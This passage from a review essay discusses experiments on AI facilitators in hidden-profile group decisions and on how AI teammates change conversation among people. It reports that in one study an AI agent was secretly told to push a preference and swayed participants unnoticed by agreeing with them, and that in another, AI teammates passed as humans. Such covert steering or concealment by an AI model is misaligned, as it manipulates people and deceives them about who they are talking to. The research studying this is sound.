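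The human teams mostly kept their initial preferences. In six of the seven that chose Gamma, at least one member had preferred Gamma before the discussion, and the same was true of all eight successful teams with the partly informed Alex. So hardly any of these teams discovered Gamma through discussion. In teams with the fully informed Alex, success did not depend on members' initial preferences.

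Teams with the partly informed Alex mentioned 58 percent of the facts that only one member held, compared with 39 percent in human teams and 79 percent in teams with the fully informed Alex. People asked the partly informed Alex for advice about three times as often as they asked the fully informed one, and each person questioned its answers about 0.9 times, compared with 0.35. But only 41 percent of these teams followed its recommendation, compared with 79 percent of teams with the fully informed Alex, and they trusted it slightly less (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale).

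Zercher and colleagues think trust explains the failure. When the fully informed Alex mentioned a fact, someone on the team had usually memorised it and could confirm it. When Alex was partly informed, nobody could confirm the facts that it alone had, so the teams grew suspicious and fell back on their own preferences.

That may be right, but the teams had good reason to reject the advice. With 24 of the 40 facts, Alex recommended the wrong candidate, just as a person with the same file would have. The teams' mistake was to discard the facts Alex supplied along with its recommendation, though a team that had caught it making a bad recommendation might well doubt the rest of what it had written. The students also rated their trust after the discussion, so the lower ratings could be a result of the disagreement instead of its cause. It would have been useful to tell some teams that Alex, like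 each student, had only one of the three files.

The experiment also had too few teams to show that a partly informed AI is useless. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 25. Alex also took a person's place, so two people and a chatbot did as well as three people, although neither kind of team did well.

The success of the fully informed Alex needs a different caveat, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it recommended Gamma, the correct choice, and confirmed in the chat logs that it did. Alone, it would have been right almost every time, yet a third of the teams using it chose wrongly. Some never got the facts from it. Of the 22 teams that had Alex list everything it knew, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that did not.

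When a company can give an AI every relevant fact, little of the hidden profile remains, and the remaining problem is reading, which current models do very well. Some real decisions are like this, because the facts sit in reference letters, old reports and email threads that no committee member will read in full. When the important facts are in people's heads, the AI has to get them from those people first.

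### More facts and no better choice

Alsobay tested whether an AI could help groups pool what they know. The five-person groups choosing a host city had three invented options, Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio. There were 30 facts, ten about each city, and each member saw 14 or 15 of them. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6 on the full set, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts each member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five started out with a reason to prefer Myloria, the wrong choice.

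Some groups had no help, some saw a one-time message urging them to share everything they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator, posting on its 90-second schedule. The human facilitators were ordinary participants given the same short instructions as the model, and neither they nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities.

Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more distinct facts than unaided groups and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. The extra facts seem to have come mainly from people who would otherwise have added nothing.

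Their choices did not improve. Eldoron won in 31 percent of unaided groups, 21 percent of those that saw the message, 30 percent of those with a human facilitator and 23 percent of those with the AI. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance, but the results make it unlikely that the AI raised the share by more than about six percentage points over no help.

Alsobay also worked out which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad facts its members had mentioned. In the groups with AI, that count favoured Eldoron, the right city, 63 percent of the time. So at least 28 of those 70 groups mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron but chose another city. Unaided groups had the same problem, with 60 percent mentioning enough facts and 31 percent choosing Eldoron.

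Groups seem to have given extra weight to facts about Myloria. A one-point change in Myloria's score was associated with almost twice as large a change in the group's choice as a one-point change in Eldoron's score was. This fits the idea that people who initially prefer an option keep judging everything else against it, though the experiment wasn't designed to show why.

A "wrong" choice here is less clearly an error than in a task with a stated rule, because nobody told these groups to count facts. A group that cared a lot about residents' noise complaints and little about humidity broke no rule it had been given. But before the experiment, Alsobay had other people rate the facts to make sure that none was overwhelming, and the worst, the noise complaints, was a dealbreaker for 17 percent of them. Earlier research also found that groups whose members all have the full set of facts from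 the start are much more likely to choose the intended option, so the scoring can't be too far from how people think.

### A facilitator that got groups to agree

In Córdova and colleagues' task, the stated rule was to choose the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, and participants had to pass a test on it before starting. Candidate A had four such ratings, and B and C had three each. Participants chatted for at least five minutes and then voted separately. Each earned $2.80, plus a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

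Of the 46 unaided groups, 15 voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 groups with private facilitators and 26 of 46 with a shared facilitator. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of A's six private attributes, significantly more than the 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase over unaided groups.

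Private facilitators improved decisions a lot, which is odd if they hardly increased the supply of facts. How often the groups agreed on any candidate may help explain this. Córdova and colleagues report how much each facilitator raised the odds that all three members voted for the same candidate, right or wrong. Their odds ratios correspond to the counts in the second row of this table.

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
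|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three voted for the same candidate | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| All three voted for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Groups that agreed were about equally likely to be right in every condition. The facilitators mainly helped more groups agree. Half of the unaided groups split their votes, which counted as a failure even if two of the three members chose A.

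This changes what the gain means, but the gain is still real. If the facilitators had only pushed people to agree, the additional agreement would have been spread roughly evenly across A, B and C. Instead, private facilitators produced 14 more unanimous groups and 11 more correct ones. However, a hiring committee split two to one would normally go with the majority or meet again. If most of the split groups leaned towards A, the facilitator did more to settle disagreements than to prevent bad hires. The split groups' votes would show whether they leaned that way.

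Groups with a facilitator voted for A more often than unaided groups, whether they were poorly or well informed. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had good reason to prefer A by the end, given their own sheet and everything others had mentioned. Where at most one member did, 6 of 28 groups voted for A without a facilitator, 15 of 33 with private facilitators and 10 of 23 with the shared one. Where two or three members did, the figures were 9 of 18, 11 of 13 and 16 of 23. Fewer groups were well informed in this sense with private facilitators than without a facilitator, 13 against 18. The researchers suggest that a private facilitator made each member take what others had said more seriously by repeating it. They call this evidence exploratory, and the number of groups in each category is small.

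### Why the experiments disagree

The two experiments are unlikely to disagree just by chance. Taken together, the facilitators in the hiring task raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 41. In the city task, groups with the AI did 9 points worse than unaided groups, with a range from about 23 worse to 6 better. These ranges don't overlap. However, the true gain in the hiring task may well be nearer the bottom of its range, since small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it.

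#### The model and the size of the group

Differences in model quality don't seem to fully explain the results. GPT-5 is a much better model than GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, took part in the largest gain because it knew the facts. GPT-4o was good at what its instructions asked for, and participants rated it higher than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information. Yet neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators improved decisions, although the humans could presumably follow a ten-minute chat about three cities.

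Using better models for every group member wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that groups made up only of AI agents, each holding some of the facts, consistently failed at hidden profiles, and then built a set of 65 such tasks to study the failure. *Consilience* (2026) describes these failures as much the same as those of human groups, and existing remedies as only partial. A single model given all the facts solves these tasks easily, so the difficulty comes mostly from dividing the facts among agents.

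Group size is also a weak explanation. In a ten-minute chat, each person in a group of five has less chance to contribute than in a group of three, and some will say nothing. The AI facilitator in the city task solved this problem by getting more people to contribute and more facts shared, but its groups still chose Myloria.

#### The timing and the kind of message

Córdova and colleagues credit their facilitator's timing and the way it matched its messages to the conversation. Comparing its private and shared versions offers a rough test. Almost everyone saw at least one summary in both. With the private facilitator, 22 percent of people received a nudge to contribute, compared with 59 percent with the shared one, where everyone saw any nudge it posted. For devil's advocate messages, the figures were 56 and 76 percent. If nudges and counterarguments mattered most, the shared facilitator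 should have done better, but the two tied exactly. I would guess that summaries mattered most, although a tie between groups of 46 could hide a difference of 20 points either way.

The devil's advocate messages were limited because the facilitator didn't have the correct answer. It argued for a rival to whichever candidate the group was settling on, so it argued for a wrong candidate whenever the group was right, and could do so even when the group was wrong. Such a message can still help by making people look at their sheets again. It should help most when everybody agrees on the wrong option from the start, as happened in the city task, but the AI in that task wasn't instructed to challenge anyone.

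#### The rule and the reward

A summary was far more useful in the hiring task because the hiring groups knew how to turn facts into a choice, while the city groups had to work that out for themselves. The example summary in GPT-5's instructions lists how many "exceptional" ratings each candidate has so far, which is a running score for people who know that the highest count wins. The facilitator never recommended anyone, but at times its summary must have come close to a recommendation. GPT-4o also had instructions to keep track of pros and cons, but the groups using it had no rule for turning the list into a choice.

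Zercher's experiment fits this pattern. The researchers gave the counting rule to Alex and told the students only that one candidate was best. The students used Alex most often to ask how much an attribute should matter.

The bonus for unanimity can't explain the gain by itself, since the unaided hiring groups had the same bonus, but it may have made people more willing to follow a facilitator's hint and agree with the group. The city groups earned a flat $3.75 whatever they chose. In 254 of the 281 groups, all the members reported the same decision, so a facilitator that mainly helps people agree had little room to help.

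#### Who favours what at the start

Probably the most important difference between the tasks is what people believed before they talked. In the city task, all five members had reason to prefer Myloria. In the hiring task, one member's sheet favoured A, another's B and the third's C.

The hiring groups therefore had two advantages. No candidate had a majority, so they couldn't agree without talking, and one person in every group already favored A, the right candidate. That person also held two of A's three privately known "exceptional" ratings. Once they had mentioned both and a colleague had added the third, A was ahead on everybody's count.

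*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 three-person groups without AI, using the selection task that Zercher's team later adapted. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when nobody had initially preferred the right candidate. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) had tested a similar idea with three-person groups choosing among three candidates for a professorship, which makes it the study most similar to the hiring task.

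So the hiring task lacks the hardest part of a hidden profile, which is that all members start with the same wrong favourite. Córdova and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest adding that condition in a future study. The facilitator in the hiring task helped people who already disagreed reach the better of their positions, whereas the facilitator in the city task would have had to talk five people out of a position they shared, using only the facts they supplied.

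This explanation is consistent with all the results, including those for the teams with the partly informed Alex, which succeeded only if someone had favoured Gamma from the start, but nobody has tested it directly. The city and hiring tasks differ in at least six ways, and it's easy to come up with a plausible explanation based on any one of them after seeing the results.

### When members have reasons to hold back

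In all three experiments people had nothing to lose by sharing a fact, but colleagues often do. One member of a hiring committee may want a candidate who would help with her project, and a branch manager may not want headquarters to know how many staff he could spare. An AI that urges everyone to share what they know will have little effect on people who have decided not to.

Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, analyse this problem with a mathematical model, without an experiment. Their main result is that giving workers better information can make them less truthful with each other. In the model, two regional managers each know whether their own region needs to grow or shrink. Each also privately prefers to be bolder or more cautious than headquarters would like. An AI announces headquarters' forecast, which determines how big the changes should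 be. The managers then report to each other through the AI, and each chooses a plan. A manager loses more the further their plan is from what they wanted, and also loses if the two plans don't match.

Suppose Dana's region needs to grow, and a forecast of 110 means that headquarters would like her to hire 110 people. If Dana is bold, she wants to hire 100 more than that, and if she is cautious, 100 fewer, which is 10. Suppose also that matching each other's plans counts for a fifth of each manager's loss. In the model, Omar then moves his own plan one sixth of the way towards whatever he thinks Dana wants. His plan also depends on what his own region needs, which Dana doesn't know and which averages out from her point of view.

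Dana is cautious and wants Omar's plan to be as close as possible to hers. He moves only a sixth of the way, so she has a reason to overstate what she wants. But the only false claim she can make is that she is bold.

| Forecast | What cautious Dana wants | Omar's move if she is honest | Omar's move if she claims to be bold | What suits Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 2 | 35 | Honesty |
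| 120 | 20 | 3 | 37 | No difference |
| 130 | 30 | 5 | 38 | Exaggeration |

If the forecast is 110, claiming to be bold would move Omar far past the 10 Dana wants. If the forecast is 130, she wants 30, and the same claim moves him to 38, which is closer than the 5 she would get by telling the truth. She still has no reason to lie about whether her region is growing. But if Omar knows the forecast is 130, he also knows that Dana would claim to be bold whether or not she is, so he learns nothing from her claim.

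In the model, headquarters can solve this by being vaguer. If the forecast can be anything from 101 to 135, its best policy is to announce the exact number when it is low or high, and otherwise to say only that it lies between about 110 and 130. Given the range, Dana plans for the average, 120, where she loses nothing by being honest, and the model assumes that she tells the truth. Headquarters gives up some precision, but the two managers can predict each other.

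That trade is worth making only when coordination is moderately important. If matching each other's plans counts for more than about 41 percent of the loss, Omar accommodates Dana so much that both managers' plans move away from what headquarters wants. The firm then does better if the AI announces the forecast exactly and the managers report only whether their regions are growing, even when a fuller honest report is possible.

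Managers may disagree with the firm about how vague the AI's forecast should be. Sinchaisri and Wang show that managers value being accommodated more than the firm values accommodating them, so the policy that is best for the firm can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly without a forecast. If the managers must agree to use the AI, the firm may have to make the forecast even vaguer to persuade them.

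Another remedy is for the AI to collect Dana's report before it announces the forecast. Suppose the forecast will be either 50 or 150. If it is 50, cautious Dana wants to cut 50 jobs although her region needs to grow, so if she hears the forecast first, she will say that her region is shrinking, misreporting a fact as well as a preference. If she has to report first, she must consider both possibilities. Omar will react three times as strongly to her report if the forecast is 150, when she does want to hire, so she can expect to do better by being honest.

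The effects are often small. In one example where the managers agree on direction, announcing the forecast in full reduces the firm's loss by 3.3 percent compared with no announcement. The best vague policy reduces it by only another 0.07 percent, so the firm might as well announce everything. The gains are larger when the managers can want opposite things and coordination matters a great deal. In one such example, a carefully designed announcement reduces the firm's loss by 4.9 percent compared with a full one, but raises the workers' own losses by 3.7 percent. These effects don't require AI, since a human go-between with the same information could follow the same policy.

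The model also assumes that people calculate perfectly and that nobody can check a report, but in a hiring committee somebody can often ask to see the file. An AI that knows who holds which kind of information, as the facilitator in the hiring task did, could make it noticeable when someone stays silent, which might encourage honesty more than any choice of timing.

Even so, the model suggests a problem with running summaries that the three experiments couldn't have detected. If a summary lists three "exceptional" ratings for A and two for B, a member who secretly wants B can see which fact to withhold. When members stand to gain from the outcome, it may be safer for the AI to collect everyone's facts privately and post the tally only when it has them all. Nobody has tried this with a real committee.

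### What would settle the question

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement fairly easily, because Alsobay has released the data and the experimental platform, including 14,343 messages and every request to the model. They could put the facilitator from the hiring task into the city task and change nothing else. If it worked there too, its timing and messages would explain its success, but if it failed, the starting preferences would be the likelier explanation.

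A fuller experiment would use a single task and vary one thing at a time:

- whether all members start with the same wrong favourite, different favourites with nobody right, or different favourites with one person right
- whether the group knows the rule for turning facts into a choice
- whether the AI stays out, only summarises, or also argues against an emerging consensus
- whether everyone gains from the right answer or one member earns more if the group picks a particular wrong one

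A future study of AI facilitators should report both the unanimous vote and the majority vote, to distinguish helping a group agree from helping it decide correctly. It should also include an AI that only reads the finished chat and names the best option. In the city task, a count of what people had said would have given the right answer in 63 percent of the AI's groups, nearly three times as often as the groups themselves got it right. A current model could do that count in seconds. If it is regularly right more often than the group that supplied the facts, a facilitator that doesn't give its view leaves out its most useful contribution.

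Recruiting enough people for these experiments would be difficult. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 31 to 45 percent correct, researchers would need about 185 groups for each of the many conditions listed above. With groups of five, that is more than 900 people per condition. Simulated participants could help narrow the list, since AI agents fail at hidden profiles in similar ways, but researchers would need to test whether a facilitator influences them as it does people. Standing teams would be even harder to recruit, and their members know things about each other, such as who always exaggerates, that could change the results.

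## What an AI participant does to conversation among the people

The hidden profile experiments scored groups mainly on the facts they mentioned and the option they chose. But in conversation, people who work together also learn who knows what, whose objections are worth waiting for, and whether others listen to them, and they bring that knowledge to the next meeting. An AI participant could improve a group's answer while reducing what its members learn about each other. It could also prompt people to speak who would otherwise have stayed silent.

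### An AI in the third seat

Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). In autumn 2025, they gave about 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded near a summit as a storm built. Midway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and hadn't registered a route, so they also had to consider what rescuers owe a reckless person. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 17 teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and a peer agent called Clever Lamarr. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and was instructed to act as a teammate rather than a helpful chatbot.

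Nixon and colleagues analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method published in 2019. The software compares the meaning of each message with that of the messages shortly before it, using lists of numbers as Ju and Aral did with advertisements. Suppose Ann writes that the storm will reach the ridge by four. Ben answers that a team leaving now would be on the ridge when it hits, and Chloe asks whether anyone has told the climber's family. Ben's message is close in meaning to Ann's, which raises his score for responsivity (the tendency to take up what others have written) and her score for social impact (the tendency to have others take up what she writes). Chloe's question raises neither score, but it scores high on newness because nobody has mentioned the family before.

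The method has three other measures. Participation is how much a person writes compared with an equal share, internal cohesion is how closely their messages resemble their own earlier ones, and communication density is how much meaning they convey per word. All the measures concern content, so a reply such as "good point, Ann" would have added little to Ben's scores, even though it would have acknowledged her more clearly than mentioning the ridge did.

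The AI wrote the most in all 16 of its teams, and in 14 of them it stuck most closely to its own earlier messages or tied for most closely. Its messages contained less new information and less meaning per word than the students' messages. The students still took up its messages about as much as each other's.

Students who had an AI teammate scored about a third lower on responsivity than students in all-human teams (0.065 against 0.098), and about a third lower on social impact (0.068 against 0.099). Their own messages were no less new or dense, so they seem to have had as much to say but built on each other's points less. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the AI may act as a "relational displacer", with students turning to it instead of to each other.

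The survey results are consistent with this. Students with an AI teammate reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though the difference was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. They also reported lower status, meaning they felt members shared voice and influence less equally, and this difference was statistically significant. The status result is partly an accurate description, since one member did write the most in every one of these teams.

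Students in the AI teams felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52). With only 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to nearly zero. Causation could also run the other way, because the AI's share of the chat will be larger if the two students have little to say to each other.

Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team widened during the session, so they describe the harm as immediate. However, tests on 33 teams could easily miss a gradual change. One would also expect an immediate gap if the AI had no effect and the teams differed only in having two students instead of three.

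### Adding an AI or removing a colleague

The main weakness of the design is that the AI took a student's place, so each student who worked with it had one human teammate instead of two. Researchers would need four kinds of team to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the missing student.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Three people against two people and an AI | What happens when an AI replaces a person (the comparison Nixon and colleagues made) |
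| Two people against two people and an AI | What an AI does when it joins a pair |
| Three people against three people and an AI | What an AI does when it joins a group of three |
| Two people against three people | What a third person changes, with no AI involved |

In Nixon and colleagues' figures, pairs of students working with an AI scored 0.065 on responsivity, compared with 0.098 for groups of three students. How much of this gap is due to the AI depends on how pairs without an AI would have scored. If they had also scored 0.065, the AI would not have reduced their responsivity, and the whole gap would come from having one colleague fewer. If they had scored 0.098, the AI would be responsible for all of it. If they had scored 0.13, because two people alone have nobody else to answer, the AI would have halved their responsivity, and the gap would understate the harm.

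Their comparison is still relevant to a manager who wants to replace a departing employee with an AI. It is less relevant to a team considering adding an AI to its existing members, which is probably the more common case.

The standard responsivity score averages how much a person takes up what each of the others in the chat, including the AI, says. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a student was ignoring the other student or the AI.

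*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) lists other limits. Only three of the students who worked with the AI were men, the study had no strong measure of decision quality, and the researchers never varied how much the AI wrote. Graffius, a teamwork consultant, concludes that the study shows the harm done by one talkative AI with little to add, not the effects of AI teammates in general. That seems right. The model was among the smallest Google offered even in 2025, and its settings capped each message at about 40 words, so it must have dominated the chat by writing often. Testing an AI that wrote a fifth of the messages, or only answered questions, would show whether the talkativeness caused the harm.

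### GPT-4 as teammate and secretary

The same laboratory had found a different result in a larger study, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by how much they would help after a crash landing on the moon or in a frozen wilderness.

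The AI behaved much like Clever Lamarr, but the students working with it were no less responsive to others than students in all-human teams. In the table, "same" means no statistically significant difference.

| Measure | AI against its teammates, both studies | Students with an AI against students without, GPT-4 study | Students with an AI against students without, Nixon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
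| Participation | Higher | Same | Lower |
| Internal cohesion | Higher | Same | Same |
| Responsivity | Same | Same | Lower |
| Social impact | Same | Same | Lower |
| Newness | Lower | Same | Same |
| Communication density | Lower | Same | Same |

Students with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on responsivity than those without it (0.092 against 0.08). So the finding that gave the later paper its title did not appear in this earlier study, which came from the same laboratory and had more than twice as many teams. The tasks could explain this, since ranking items gives everyone the same 15 things to talk about, while a moral dilemma requires people to respond to each other's values. The models and their instructions also differed, and with 33 teams in the later study, the difference in results could also be due to chance.

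The scores in the participation row measure each member's distance from an equal share, so they add up to zero within each team. If the AI is above its share, the students together must be below theirs. In the GPT-4 study, the AI sent an average of 23 messages and each student 17, so the AI's share was 40 percent, seven points above an equal third. In the later study, the students' lower scores follow automatically from the AI's higher score, although SmarterArticles treats them as a sign that the AI crowded the students out.

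GPT-4's messages averaged about 31 words, against 8 for its teammates' messages. (The paper prints these two figures in each other's columns, but its text makes clear which is which.) Multiplying these averages by the number of messages gives the AI about 700 of every 980 words in its teams. The two students wrote about 270 words between them, compared with about 600 among the three students in an all-human team. Each student therefore wrote roughly a third fewer words when one teammate was an AI, and had far more to read. GPT-4 had been told to write short, natural replies but didn't reliably do so. Newer models are better at this, so the volume may be the easiest problem to fix.

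Choi and colleagues also read the transcripts and found that students usually worked out which teammate was the AI from its flat tone and long messages. The students then began to use it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list again or remind them what was left, and they checked their judgements with it. Choi and colleagues think the students reasoned less as a result. The researchers also counted kinds of words and found that students who worked with the AI used more socially oriented language, which they interpret as the students taking on the social side of the teamwork. However, a word count doesn't show whom a message is for, and in these chats students often addressed polite, social words such as "please" and "remind us" to the AI.

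At the end of one session, a student praised the team by writing "fire". The AI replied that fire can't burn on the moon without oxygen and recalled where the team had ranked the matches. The student explained the expression, and the other student typed a laugh. An AI's misunderstanding can apparently bring its human teammates closer together, at least for a moment.

### Borrowed words and shared enemies

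Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) found something similar in a laboratory. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, they ran two randomised experiments on whether an AI affects how people talk to each other, not only how they talk to the AI.

In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to write replies to five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT suggest warm replies for some people and formal ones for others. It suggested "sorry" to 35 people in the warm condition but only 3 in the formal one, and "regarding" showed the opposite pattern. Afterwards each person had a five-minute interview with an experimenter who didn't know which version they had used. The researchers counted how many words in each thing a person said had also appeared in ChatGPT's suggestions to that person, then made the same count using the suggestions to a randomly chosen person from the other condition.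 This comparison matters because anyone who has just dealt with complaints will say "customer" and "response", whatever the AI wrote.

People used 3.00 words per utterance from their own version of ChatGPT and 2.79 from the other version. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is more than these counts support. People were speaking to an interviewer, and nobody tested whether colleagues who used different versions would understand each other less well.

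The second experiment used 20 teams of three or four people, who spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of puzzles about cursed treasure. A voice called the Puzzle Master interrupted at fixed intervals with recorded messages, so the teams couldn't have a conversation with it. Half the teams heard useful hints and half heard misleading or empty ones, and within each half the voice sounded either human or robotic.

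To measure the effect on language, the researchers tracked what teams called each object. If a team switched from "diamonds" to "gems" just after the voice said "gems", while its names for other objects stayed the same, the researchers attributed the switch to the voice. With a human-sounding voice, the share of mentions that used the AI's term rose by about 15 percentage points when the hints were useful and 11 when they were not. With a robotic voice, it rose by 6 points when the hints were useful and didn't rise when they weren't. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, as you would expect if they hoped it was a hint.

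How far team members agreed about the task, and how cohesive they were, depended on the combination of the AI's voice and the quality of its hints. Members filled in a questionnaire on how far they agreed about strategy, and the researchers counted pronouns because groups that say "we" tend to be closer. Teams that heard bad hints in a human-sounding voice agreed less about the task and seldom said "we". Teams that heard bad hints in a robotic voice agreed more and showed the strongest cohesion. Riedl and colleagues think people can easily treat a useless robot as an outsider and unite against it, but find this harder when the useless member sounds like one of them.

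This explanation is attractive but rests on only five teams per condition. The researchers added up the pronouns across each condition's teams, so one talkative team could account for much of a difference. The test for the shared picture treated 69 people as independent although they worked in 20 teams, and its reported statistic and p-value don't match. Every team worked with an AI voice, so the experiment can show that different kinds of voice affected cohesion differently, but not whether having an AI raised or lowered it.

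Riedl and colleagues conclude that exposure to an AI changes how people work together, whether or not they trust it. Most participants did not regard the Puzzle Master as a team member, yet they picked up its words. The researchers acknowledge that printed instructions would probably have had a similar effect, but reply that a company can read and correct an instruction sheet and can't check everything a generative AI will write. The experiment is therefore good evidence that colleagues adopt an AI's vocabulary and focus, but weak evidence that an AI influences them differently from any other source of text.

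### A seat at the table or a room next door

Teams can decide where to place an AI in a discussion, even if they can't control everything it says. Johnson and colleagues asked 18 pairs of friends, coworkers or partners to hold three video-call discussions with a GPT-4o voice agent called Lisa. Each pair tried three layouts: Lisa at the table, at the edge until invited in, and in a separate room.

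In the discussions, the pair acted as consultants to a school. In one, they had to set priorities for the first school on Mars. One person was told to favour gyms and mental health spaces, though not very strongly, and the other to insist on science laboratories. Lisa was secretly instructed to push for creative and cultural spaces. This let the researchers track whose preference gained ground and whether the pair noticed Lisa's.

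When Lisa, the AI, was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined her suggestions more critically. But they also felt obliged by politeness to respond to her, which gave her more chances to influence them. One participant's remark, "I felt bad after we ignored her", became the paper's title. When each person consulted Lisa alone, the pairs were more competitive. People came back with arguments for the position they already held, and they didn't notice that Lisa was persuading them, because she did it by agreeing with them.

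The professional teams in Johnson's earlier study had hoped that people with private access to the AI would filter its claims for the group. The experiment suggests that people do this less well than the teams had hoped, because they pass on whatever supports their own views.

It is hard to tell whether Lisa's visibility or people's control over her caused these differences, because she was most visible in the layout where they had the least control and least visible where they had the most. A version in which she sat at the table but people could mute her would help to separate the two. There was also no discussion without Lisa, so the study can't show whether any of these ways of including an AI is better than leaving it out. However, the participants already knew each other, so the results may apply to real teams better than those from students with random nicknames.

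The separate rooms resemble how most people use AI at work. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes teams that reported a similar isolation. One called AI a multiplier for personal work and "not team work", and another complained that a summary drafted by Claude was full of acronyms its readers couldn't follow. From these remarks, the paper hypothesizes that private sessions weaken a team because colleagues can't see what the AI and its user discussed, but it doesn't claim to have shown this.

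An AI participant can also affect who appears to lead. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants took the perspective of a team lead or a member. They often saw a very competent, very proactive AI as boss-like and felt that it overshadowed the lead. An equally competent AI that held back seemed more like a teammate. An incompetent but proactive one seemed like a junior employee whom the lead had to keep correcting. If these results carry over to real teams, more competent models will overshadow leads more unless designers also make them speak less.

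### Teammates who passed for people

All these participants knew, or soon worked out, that one member was an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, Yan and colleagues hid this information. In 2025 they put 905 people into three-member text chats in which every member, human or AI, had the display name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Some groups had one or two AI members, but participants didn't learn this until the end. They did a task alone, discussed it for ten minutes, and did it again alone. The tasks were ranking items for survival in the cold, resolving an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car, and creative writing.

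The researchers gave each AI either a supportive personality, which encouraged others and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned and objected. People teamed with contrarian AIs reported less psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without embarrassment or punishment, and outside raters judged their discussions worse. Supportive AIs improved the rated quality of discussion but did not change psychological safety. People were poor at telling which teammates were AIs, and the effects remained when the researchers adjusted for how well each person had spotted them.

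An earlier experiment by Yan (2025) compared a supportive AI, a contrarian AI and no AI among 217 students who discussed the same kind of car dilemma in groups of three. Discussions with the supportive AI contained more claims backed by reasons. Together, the two studies suggest that an AI's manner strongly affects the discussion, which complicates the case for devil's advocate messages like those in the hiring experiment. People may welcome an occasional objection from a facilitator but not ten minutes of objections from an apparent colleague.

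But in the larger study, only the groups with two people and one AI bear on conversation among people. These groups included 361 of the 905 participants. Another 266 participants were each the only human in a group with two AIs, so their answers show how a person feels when the chatbots around them seem to be people.

The study also had no human contrarians, so it can't show whether an objecting AI is any more damaging than an objecting person. The researchers also told no one during the task that AIs were taking part. Adjusting for whether people guessed correctly is a poor substitute for telling half of them, because those who guess correctly may differ in other ways, such as how much time they spend with chatbots. The study therefore can't show whether the same messages would do less harm if people knew a machine wrote them, in which case labelling an AI would protect the group. Most workplaces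 will disclose their AI participants, so they need results from groups that were told.

### Who gets to speak

There is some evidence that AI can also broaden participation. In the city experiment, an AI facilitator raised the share of groups in which every member contributed at least one new fact. Johnson and colleagues mention several older chatbots, including DebateBot, that were built to make people participate more evenly. All of these are facilitators, whereas the AIs that dominated the student teams were peers that gave their own opinions on the task.

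For peer agents, the most favourable result comes from *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), which compared teams of three people with teams of two people and an AI. Members split the turns about as evenly in both, but split the words much less evenly when one member was an AI. The AI often endorsed what people wrote, while people rarely endorsed the AI's messages and directed their acknowledgements to their human teammates. This doesn't fit well with the idea that an AI takes the place of the other person, though the study didn't check whether people acknowledged each other as often as they would have without the AI.

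A score for how evenly a whole team participates can mislead if one member is an AI, because it mixes how much the AI writes with how the people's words divide among themselves. Suppose an AI writes 70 percent of the words and Ann and Ben write 15 percent each. The team looks very uneven, but the two people contribute equally. If the AI instead writes 34 percent, Ann 60 percent and Ben 6 percent, the AI has written about an equal share, but Ben has hardly spoken. A company that worries about quiet employees needs to look at the people's shares separately.

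Spoken conversation may suffer more than typed chat. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), team members had separate roles in controlling a shared system, and in some teams an AI agent handled the thrust. The teams with the AI talked less often and more briefly. When the task became harder, all-human teams talked slightly more, while teams with the AI talked less. That is worrying because a team under pressure usually has more to coordinate. However, the AI again took a role that a person would have had, so these teams had one fewer person to talk.

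### Separating the causes

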